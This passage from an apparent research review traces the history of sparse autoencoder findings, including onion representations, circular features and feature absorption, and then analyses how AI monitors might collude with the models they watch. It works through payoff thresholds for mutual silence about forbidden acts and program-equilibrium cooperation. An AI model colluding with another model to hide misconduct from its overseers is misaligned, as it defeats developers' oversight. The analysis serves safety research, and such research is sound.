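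The smallest networks stored each symbol as one direction, whatever its position, and recorded the position by the size of the vector. With invented sizes, the memory for the sequence C, A, B might be

$$m=1\cdot v_C+0.1\cdot v_A+0.01\cdot v_B$$

where $v_C$ is the direction for the symbol C. The largest term dominates, so the network outputs C. It then subtracts that term, which leaves A as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

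In this scheme, a vector's size encodes its symbol's position rather than its strength, so shrinking the vector to a tenth of its size moves the symbol to a later position. No direction belongs to any one position, because every direction cuts through all the layers. A linear method applied to the finished memory therefore can't recover the sequence. The onion helps a small network because it needs only 30 directions to store 30 symbols in nine positions, while a separate direction for each symbol in each position would require 270.

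Csordás and colleagues expected a more conventional encoding, so they first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, then for one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The smallest networks had neither, although they repeated at least 95 per cent of the sequences correctly. The researchers then saw that the networks' internal gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, and guessed that magnitude encoded each symbol's position. They tested each idea by editing the network's memory to replace a symbol and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence.

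| Assumption behind the edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion layers | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edits also worked on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position, so their success isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion. The evidence depends just as much on the failure of the other edits. Small size alone doesn't explain that failure, because those edits worked on equally small networks trained to output the sequence without feeding each answer back in.

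This is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that networks represent everything linearly, but it comes from tiny networks of a type that language models no longer use. With more units, the networks used linear storage instead. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that large language models might still face similar pressure because they must fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

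### Who expected features with several dimensions

Several people had found or suggested something similar before the weekday circle was reported, so calling it an empirical discovery is too simple. Olah admitted in 2024 that he and his colleagues had promised an appendix on multi-dimensional features in the 2022 paper but never published it. At least some of the people who popularised the premise behind sparse autoencoders therefore knew that it needed extending before others built the tool on it.

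Also in 2022, Ziming Liu and others trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks that learned the general rule arranged the numbers in a circle. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others worked out how such a network uses the circle to add. Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, who worked on the 2022 study, also worked on the weekday paper, whose calendar questions came from this line of research.

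Olah and Joshua Batson described the general idea in May 2023 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They suggested that real features may lie on a manifold, a continuous shape such as a curve or surface, and trained a toy network on features spaced around a circle. They reported signs of "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous range as separate units, but called their results extremely preliminary and suspected that faulty training caused some of the effect. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in the weekdays more than three years later. *Circuits Updates* also noted that the linear representation hypothesis "isn't known to be true".

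*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) also reported a curved representation that year, in a real language model. GPT-2 adds a vector to each word to mark its position in the text. Yedidia plotted these vectors and found that they formed a spiral. Each vector has 768 numbers, but three dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the vectors. Yedidia had no explanation for the shape and thought its resemblance to the arithmetic circles might be a coincidence. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the helix was found before their circles, but point out that it represents positions in the text, not a concept the text is about. They also credit Bricken and others at Anthropic with speculating about feature manifolds in a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

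The most precise theoretical prediction came from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai posted the result on a forum on 16 April, the month before the weekday paper appeared. The prediction drew on computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible.

One illustration is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each stage of the cycle a probability of one third. If the observer then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The next digit is therefore random with probability two thirds and the fixed 0 with probability one third. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the cycle is about to start again.

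The observer's belief at each moment consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Two of them determine the third, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and a single direction cannot represent it. For another source with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict that source's output. They used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its activation vectors of 64 numbers, and found a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data they hadn't used for the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the regression had not forced the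 data into the expected shape.

The theory specifies which beliefs an ideal observer must distinguish, but it does not imply that a network will store them in a plane. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts another of their sources perfectly without storing beliefs linearly. The linearity was therefore an experimental finding. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later found, in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, that transformers form intermediate fractals closely related to those of an ideal observer but not identical to them.

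These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, which are much simpler than English. The theory didn't predict the weekday circle either, though Shai and colleagues mention it as something their framework might one day explain. They deserve credit for deriving a two-dimensional representation before measuring it, but they did so only in toy models.

Engels and colleagues found that large language models have features of this kind for ordinary concepts, and that changing a position on the circle changes the model's answer. This was not an empirical surprise, because they were looking for such features. The toy models had made the result plausible but had not established it.

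| Entry | Features that are not single directions |
|---|---|
| First stated | 2022, Elhage and colleagues, by argument, with a promised appendix that never appeared |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | 2022, circles in small arithmetic networks; April 2024, a fractal derived from theory and then found |
| First measured in the tool on real models | May 2024, Engels and colleagues, circles in groups of latents from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, in a search for such features |
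| First acted on | May 2024, the same team, reading latents in groups |
| Transmission | Two authors shared with the 2022 work on arithmetic; citation of the helix and of the speculation about manifolds |
| Specificity | A class of methods that includes the tool |
| Counterfactual | Likely within a year anyway, since several groups were already close |
| Gaps in the record | The missing appendix, forum posts, and a title and hypothesis that changed after publication |
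| Verdict | Mixed: toy models and theory came first, and a deliberate search found the features in real models |

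## Sparse autoencoders and latents that miss cases

Even when a feature lies along a single direction, its latent may not fire every time the feature is present. For example, a latent for words beginning with S misses "short" because a more specific latent, for the word "short" itself, fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found this problem while testing autoencoders trained on a real language model. In September 2024 they named it feature absorption, because the more specific latent takes over cases from the general one. But seven months earlier, Demian Till had published an argument that predicted something very similar, and one of Chanin's co-authors had commented on Till's drafts.

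### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and others at Anthropic trained autoencoders of several sizes and found that one latent in a small autoencoder often corresponded to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern they called feature splitting. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while another with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that the model's true features might be finer still, and that each autoencoder summarised them at a different level of detail.

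Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested that an autoencoder may create specific latents by merging the model's more general features. The model might have separate features for the word "the", mathematical prose and topology, which the autoencoder combines into one latent because doing so lowers its loss. A larger autoencoder has room for more of these combinations, so it would produce increasingly specific latents whether or not the model had such specific features.

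### Till's argument

Till imagined a model with three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature gets its own latent, but then two latents have to fire whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. If the third latent represents the combination of 1 and 2 instead, only one has to fire when they occur together, but feature 3 has no latent.

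Till gave no figures, but we can calculate them from the autoencoder's loss function. Suppose the three features are perpendicular directions of strength 1, and the weight $\alpha$ on the sparsity penalty is 0.1. Using one latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs. Dropping feature 3 raises the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss without feature 3 if that feature occurs less than about a sixteenth as often as the pair.

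Till pointed out that the autoencoder saves nothing unless the latents for features 1 and 2 switch off when the combination latent fires, and that the encoder would need inhibitory weights to do this. When a reader asked for a worked example, another reader described the two features as the axes of a graph. A latent that adds the second coordinate and subtracts the first will fire on feature 2 alone and give zero when both features are present.

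This is essentially the gap that Chanin and colleagues later measured. But Till treated it as a technical requirement, and worried more that rare features would be missed and that people would mistake combinations for basic features. The post didn't warn that a latent with a sensible label might miss some cases without anyone noticing.

Till doubted that a larger autoencoder or a different penalty weight would solve the problem, and proposed an extra penalty on latents whose decoder directions were not perpendicular. One reader tried this on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents, but the test didn't show that the penalty produced better latents. Another reader examined an autoencoder that the researcher Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2, and found that its directions were much closer together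 than random ones would be. Latents that share components would produce this pattern, but so would features that are similar to begin with.

### A test with four features

Three weeks after Till's post, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a small network in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. The network's inputs had four features in two pairs, such as red or green and circle or square. Every input had one feature from each pair, and all four combinations were equally common. The network stored the features as directions in a plane, arranged like the points of a compass, with the two members of each pair opposite each other.

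An autoencoder that found the true features would have a separate latent for each colour and each shape. Most of those that Anders and colleagues trained instead learned latents for combinations, such as red circles or green circles. Changing the penalty weight and the learning rate across two orders of magnitude didn't reliably prevent this.

Anders and colleagues conceded that the set-up was contrived. If every input is a coloured shape, "red circle" is arguably as natural a unit as "red". They therefore let 75 per cent of the inputs contain only one feature. More of the autoencoders then found the true features, but some still learned combinations, and no setting reliably prevented this. Using only two pairs of features is also a special case, because it gives as many combinations as features, four of each. Two sets of ten would give 20 features and 100 combinations, with each combination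 much rarer than the features in it, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to find the true features in that case.

Till's remedy, a penalty on the angles between latents, failed in this model because the angles between the diagonals are the same as those between the compass points, so both sets get the same penalty. One version of the penalty also made some latents collapse onto the same direction. Anders and colleagues thought the remedy might still help in other models.

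### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues found the evidence from a real language model during a project with a different purpose, which was to evaluate Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They wanted a task on which they could check every answer, so they chose identifying the first letter of a word. Gemma 2 2B receives text as whole words or fragments, not individual letters, but it is good at naming a word's first letter.

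For each letter, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from the model's activation vectors and the correct answers. In each of more than 200 autoencoders, they then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. A second way of choosing the latent gave nearly identical results.

Autoencoders with few active latents tended to have letter latents that rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Those with many active latents tended to miss fewer of the right words but fire on more of the wrong ones. No single setting suited every letter, because rare letters such as Z did best with the fewest active latents, while others did best with 30 to 50.

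The S latent, from layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.81. A latent scores 1 only if it fires on every S-word and on nothing else. Where the S latent did not fire on "short", another latent that responds to variants of that word fired instead. In a typical case of this kind, the second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with the probe's, while identical directions would have a similarity of 1.

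That small overlap affected the model's output. Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for the correct letter over the average of the other 25. In a typical case, removing the absorbing latent lowered that preference by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent lowered it by less than 0.5. So the model was still using the information that the word begins with S, but that information was in a latent that anyone would label "short".

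They also tried to change the letter the model named by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. This often worked with the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, but the averages didn't show that the edit succeeded completely on some words and did nothing on others. Switching off the latent for a harmful behaviour might likewise suppress it in some cases and have no effect in others.

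### Counting the gaps

A latent can miss a word for many reasons, so Chanin and colleagues defined absorption narrowly. They first identified all the latents that track a given letter by adding latents to a small classifier for as long as each new one raised the classifier's F1 by at least 0.03. This kept ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L, from counting as absorption.

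They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all of these latents stayed at zero. They counted such a word as absorbed if another active latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and its effect on the answer was at least 1 logit larger than any other latent's. The thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, but Chanin and colleagues report that a range of values gave similar results.

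Absorption rates varied widely between letters and between autoencoders. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity didn't solve the problem, and absorption affected even latents that caught most of the words they should. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the definition leaves out letter latents that fire weakly when they should fire strongly and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The definition also can't be used after layer 17. By about layer 18, the model has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's latents no longer affects the answer.

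The comparison is arguably unfair, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the autoencoder didn't. Chanin and colleagues reply that they judged each latent by what a person inspecting its record would expect it to do. That standard is fair when people use latents as detectors, but less fair when they only want a rough idea of what a model represents.

The method's main limitation is that it only works when the correct answers are already known. Nobody has a reliable list of when a language model is being deceptive, whereas it is easy to check whether a word begins with S. Absorption would therefore be hardest to detect in the latents that matter most for safety. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model reaches an answer, because a spelling rule that should involve one latent may involve that latent plus dozens of others for individual words.

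### Why training favours the gap

Suppose a parent feature, "begins with S", is present in 25 per cent of inputs. Its child, "short", is present in 5 per cent, always with the parent. Each has strength 1, and their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular. Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise an autoencoder could reduce its penalty by pairing small activations with long directions.

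With one latent per feature, one latent fires on the 20 per cent of inputs that have only the parent, and two fire on the 5 per cent that have both. The average penalty, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is

$$0.20\times 1+0.05\times(1+1)=0.30$$

Under absorption, the child's latent points halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$. When both features are present, the activation vector is $f_1+f_2$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so this latent can rebuild it alone by firing at about 1.41. The parent's latent stays at zero. The average penalty is now

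$$0.20\times 1+0.05\times\sqrt{2}\approx 0.27$$

Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the solution with the lower penalty has the lower total loss. The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25. This average matters more for Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders penalize the number of active latents rather than how strongly they activate.

The parent's latent switches off when both features are present because its encoder direction is $f_1-f_2$. The encoder's output is 1 for the parent alone and $1-1=0$ for both features together. The decoder direction is still $f_1$, so someone who looked only at the decoder would see a perfect S latent.

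A later version of Chanin and colleagues' paper proves a more general result. It introduces a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's latent supplies the rest. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of both features and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone, the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

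This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. Holding the length at 1 makes the reduction smaller, but complete absorption still gives the lowest value.

| Degree of absorption, $\delta$ | Parent's latent when both features are present | Average penalty in the proof | Average penalty with directions of length 1 |
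|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

Two weeks after the paper first appeared, the same team built the toy model described in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), using exactly these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly the value the arithmetic gives.

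Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent fired at about 0.2 alongside the child instead of 1, and didn't fire if the parent was weaker than usual. The team also let the child occur without the parent 5 per cent of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 with a light penalty but didn't fire when the penalty was four times as heavy.

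Removing the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent absorption if something else enforces sparsity. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the few most active latents for each input. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy version of this design too, because merging two features into one latent allows another latent to be active.

### What the discoverers knew of Till

Till thanked Joseph Bloom for comments on drafts. Anders and colleagues also thanked Bloom for comments and discussions, and based their training code partly on his. Bloom then supervised the absorption project and co-wrote its paper, so the team very likely had access to the earlier argument.

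There is little sign that the team used it, however. Neither the September 2024 text nor the later version with the proof lists Till in its references. In the September text, the team only suspects the link between sparsity and co-occurring features. They note that toy models without such features, like those of Elhage and colleagues, don't predict absorption, and say it should be possible to demonstrate absorption in a toy model. They don't mention that Anders and colleagues had shown something similar in March, although they cited that work in October when they presented their own toy models.

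At about this time, a reader asked Bloom how the latent could "know" not to activate on certain words. Bloom replied "I don't know" and offered some hypotheses. One was that the encoder can exclude particular words because its weights are separate from the decoder's. Till's post had described those inhibitory weights in February, but Bloom may have forgotten the passage or not connected it with the new results.

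In the discussion under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a team member recalled that they had been evaluating Gemma Scope and found latents with gaps "that didn't make sense". The theory came first, and someone who had read it helped make the measurement, but the measurement seems to have begun with this puzzling result.

### Later theories and older mathematics

The proof in Chanin and colleagues' paper compares arrangements within one family of weights. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a condition that must hold for any arrangement that training could settle on. It links the angle between two latents to the values that one takes while the other is off. In the example above, the child's latent is always zero when the parent's is off, so two perpendicular directions fail the condition. One latent per feature is therefore not even a local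 optimum, because absorbing even a tiny amount of the parent lowers the loss. Dorrell writes that "an optimal feature will never turn on only while another is active".

Dorrell also considered wider autoencoders, which keep dividing their categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. This undermines the hope that larger autoencoders approach a model's true features and supports Till's view that splitting reflects the tool more than the model. An autoencoder would break up a hierarchy even if the language model had one, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks general concepts.

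These results describe an ideal solution that ignores the limits of a real encoder, so Dorrell checked real autoencoders against the conditions. The autoencoders met the conditions on their training data but failed more often as the data became less similar to it. The check may therefore warn users when they apply an autoencoder to unfamiliar text.

Much of this mathematics is older than the tool. Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, which represents data as sparse sums of learned directions. There is a large literature on when such methods are identifiable, meaning that the data determines the directions. Dorrell adapted Gribonval and Schnass's 2010 techniques, which give conditions for a local optimum without assuming how the data arose. Dorrell credits Till, and Chanin and colleagues, with the link between sparsity and hierarchy, and describes the new work as giving that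 link a firmer basis.

Nobody appears to have applied the 2010 techniques to this problem before autoencoders became popular. Many of the other results assume a particular model of how the data arises and show when a method recovers the true directions. Someone building an autoencoder could easily have been reassured by these results, as an engineer might have been by the literature on Bradley–Terry rankings.

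*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It proves that an autoencoder recovers the true features if they are extremely rare, but it assumes that features occur independently, which rules out parent and child features. The paper also identifies another way for latents to miss cases. If two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, the activation vector contains only the difference, 0.2, so the first feature's latent fires at 0.2 and the second's doesn't fire. Absorption is a separate problem, since it occurs even when features are perpendicular and don't interfere.

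Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explained absorption differently. In their example, one latent responds to border collies and another to all other breeds of dog. They proved that hierarchies make such patterns possible and that training can get stuck in them, even though a better solution exists. If this were the only cause, a better training procedure would cure absorption, but on Chanin and colleagues' account it would make absorption worse, because the loss rewards it. The toy models favour Chanin and colleagues' account for the standard design. Tang and colleagues' main analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty and approximates the loss using inputs with one active feature, so it doesn't consider how absorption reduces that penalty when parent and child features occur together.

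Identifiability can also be a misleading goal. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) showed that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different latents, and that even two encoders with an identical set of directions can activate different ones. The paper proposed changes that make the results more consistent, but its guarantee assumes, among other things, that for any latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. If the latents for "begins with S" and "short" both activate on the word "short", they break this assumption, because any two inputs that share the second latent also share the first. The assumption can hold if the "short" latent absorbs the other, so that "begins with S" no longer activates on "short". An autoencoder could therefore meet the standard for consistency by missing the same cases every time it is trained.

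### Attempts at a remedy

The gap arises only when the encoder and decoder use different directions, so the absorption researchers tried forcing the two to match. In their toy models, this removed absorption completely, even with more features than dimensions, but made the reconstruction less accurate. A reader pointed out that early sparse autoencoders had already used matching weights. Anthropic had suggested separating them, partly because that helped to distinguish similar features, and some of the apparent improvement may have been absorption.

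*Broken Latents* (2024), a sequel, reports that autoencoders with matched weights still seemed to show absorption, or something like it, on the language model Gemma 2 2B. In toy models, matching the weights failed when the autoencoder had fewer latents than there were true features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can be sure that an autoencoder has enough latents.

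Another approach accepts that latents are mixtures and splits them afterwards. Chanin and colleagues describe work by Bussmann and others, who trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This work came before the absorption paper and gave evidence from a language model that latents could combine features, as Till had argued, but it didn't show that the general latents failed to activate.

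Matryoshka autoencoders must rebuild each vector at several levels of detail. The coarse levels have too few latents to give every word its own, which should keep the general latents from missing cases. Tang and colleagues compared this design with TopK and BatchTopK, which limit the number of active latents directly. They also tested their own remedy, feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows.

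The experiments used artificial data with 1,000 known features, and then the internal representations of a model that processes photographs. No true features were available for the photographs, so the experiments used the average representation of each image category instead. The match score in the table is the average cosine similarity between each of these directions and the closest latent.

| Design | Artificial features recovered | With anchoring | Match on photographs | With anchoring |
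|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The Matryoshka design did better on the photographs but had no advantage on the artificial data. Tang and colleagues' description of the artificial data mentions no hierarchy, so it didn't test the design on the hierarchical features it is meant for. Anchoring helped in every case, and much more on the photographs, although an average image is only a stand-in for a feature. None of these figures measures absorption directly. Anchoring also requires the researcher to know some features in advance, so it helps least with features nobody has thought to look for.

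The standard design, with the sparsity penalty described earlier, recovered none of the 1,000 artificial features to the required accuracy. Its average match was 0.21, and a rough calculation suggests that random directions would have scored about 0.15. This poor result may reflect the training settings as much as the design. But the data followed the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so the result shows that the tool can fail even when the hypothesis is true.

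### Credit for the discovery

Till derived the main mechanism of absorption from the loss function before anyone had measured it, and described it specifically enough to suggest an experiment in which researchers find a combination latent and check whether the latents for its parts stop firing. Theory therefore anticipated absorption more clearly than it did either of the previous cases. It deserves less credit, though, because Till was trying to explain splitting, which Bricken and others had found in data, and the team that measured absorption seems to have found it independently of Till.

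The warning probably saved little time, because anyone who compared a latent with a list of correct answers would have found the cases the latent missed, and researchers were starting to do that in 2024. The theory was more useful once those misses were known, because it explained why changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity wouldn't eliminate them.

| Entry | Latents that miss cases |
|---|---|
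| First stated | February 2024, Till, by argument from the loss function |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | February 2024, Till's argument; March 2024, combinations in a toy model; October 2024, absorption in a toy model |
| First measured in the tool on real models | September 2024, Chanin and colleagues, in more than 200 Gemma Scope autoencoders, while evaluating how well latents track first letters |
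| First acted on | March 2024, Anders and colleagues, a test of Till's extra penalty, which didn't help in a toy model |
| Transmission | Bloom commented on Till's drafts and co-wrote the absorption paper, which doesn't cite Till |
| Specificity | This tool and very nearly this failure |
| Counterfactual | Likely within a year anyway, since any check against correct answers would show the gaps |
| Gaps in the record | Optimality conditions from 2010 that nobody had applied; forum posts missing from the paper's references; a proof added after the first version |
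| Verdict | Theoretical anticipation, prompted by earlier data on splitting |

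## Monitors that might collude with the models they watch

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which gains nothing when one of its latents misses a word, a monitor might gain something by leaving misconduct out of its report. That report would look just like an honest one about a well-behaved agent. Economists studied this problem in human supervisors decades before language models began checking each other's work. The experiments came later, and some of their results don't fit the economists' account.

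### Supervisors who side with the people they watch

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models an organisation with three levels. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. One of Tirole's examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker, and another is the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a PhD student.

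In the main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can tell only whether the parts have arrived, so an engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, paying the engineer a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer earns the same whatever the report says. The principal can then use the report to set the worker's pay.

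A fixed salary fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because even a small favour makes lying worthwhile. Economists usually conclude from such models that the supervisor must gain more by reporting a fault than the agent can offer for hiding it. A worker who would lose 10 from a bad report might offer favours worth up to 10, so the principal has to pay the engineer more than 10 for reporting. If a favour that costs the worker 10 is worth only 6 to the engineer, a little over 6 is enough.

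However, paying for reports doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the principal pays the engineer 10 for each reported fault and fines the worker 10. Their combined income is the same whether or not a fault is reported, so they can agree in advance to share the money in a way that leaves the worker no reason to be careful. Tirole found that secret rewards could make the engineer useless as a supervisor in this example. The principal can solve this by tying the engineer's pay to an independent sign of quality, such as customers' complaints.

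Tirole also argued that long relationships help supervisors and agents to collude. That might explain why organisations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants, though the evidence was indirect. More direct evidence came from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public bodies, where foremen often sided with their workers and managers struggled to get reliable information from them.

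The model appeared in a journal in 1986, and others extended it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished supervisors who misreport what they find from supervisors who agree not to look. They found that the principal can ignore agreements not to look if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. With an AI monitor, such agreements might be harder to detect than misreporting, because a monitor that only skims a log writes nothing that contradicts its report.

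A watched model could give an AI monitor a reason to stay silent, even though the monitor has no obvious use for a bribe. If the two sometimes swap roles, the model could offer not to report the monitor when its turn comes to watch. It could also offer an outcome that both of them want.

### Mutual silence as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two models review each other's work, and each has done something that the developers forbid. Each can report the other or stay silent. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat such a case as a Prisoner's Dilemma if each model is tempted to report the other. Silence then counts as cooperation, and mutual silence is collusion. With invented payoffs, each model's position looks like this:

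| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

Economists call the payoff for reporting alone $T$ (5 here), for mutual silence $R$ (3), for mutual reporting $P$ (1) and for staying silent alone $S$ (0). If the models meet only once, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. So both report, as the developers want, and each gets 1.

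Repeated meetings change this, because a model that reports today may lose the other's silence tomorrow. Suppose each model stays silent until the other reports, and from then on always reports. Each model multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, for every round it has to wait. Permanent silence is then worth $3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots$, or $3/(1-\delta)$. Reporting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Silence is at least as good if

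$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ge 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}=0.5$$

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the two models will meet again. A value of 0.5 means an average of two meetings in total, and 0.9 means ten.

Developers could give a model a bonus for reporting when the other stays silent. A bonus of 4 raises $T$ to 9 and the threshold to 0.75. If the discount factor is 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 16 to push the threshold above it, more than five times what each model gets from mutual silence. The threshold stays below 1 however large the bonus is, so this kind of bonus can't rule out collusion between models that give enough weight to future payoffs.

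A bonus for every report, whether or not the other model also reports, works much better because it makes mutual reporting less costly.

| Bonus | Threshold if only a lone report earns it | Threshold if every report earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Collusion never pays |
| 16 | 0.90 | Collusion never pays |

But with a bonus of 4 for every report, two models that accuse each other get 5 each, while two that stay silent get 3. The models would do best to accuse each other even if neither had done anything wrong. The developers would then have to check the accusations, which is the job they wanted the monitor to do.

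The threshold shows when collusion between two models can last, but not whether it will start, because mutual reporting is stable at every discount factor.

The result also depends heavily on the goals that the payoffs give the models. Both models must prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, and a monitor whose only goal is accurate reporting does not. Each must also value what the developers offer. For a language model, a "bonus" is a reward during training or a line in a prompt, and it isn't clear that either would outweigh some other goal once the model is in use.

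Finally, the calculation assumes that each model cares only about its own payoff. If each cared about their combined payoff instead, mutual silence would be worth 6, a lone report 5 and mutual reporting 2, so silence would be better whatever the other model did. Such models would collude in a single meeting, without the threat of punishment.

### Programs that inspect each other

Selfish agents can also collude in a single meeting if each can inspect the other before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

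One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it in the game above, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This cooperation is fragile because renaming one variable in one copy ends it.

Bárász and others in 2014, and Critch and others in 2022, studied programs that rely on proof instead. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because a reliable proof system cannot prove a false statement.

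Critch and others showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy seems to need the other to go first. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. The code guarantees that if this statement has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

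In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues translated this theory into Lean, a proof-checking language, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The team also settled an open question about how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

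Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so by symmetry the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. A model that reports unless it can prove the other will stay silent would therefore betray one that stays silent unless it can prove the other will report.

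Real models rarely have complete access to each other, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. They used eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 for $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$. Each program received a probability for each of the eight possible opponents, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with under full transparency was high enough. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

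Collusion appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the information was about how opponents behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the opponents' code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

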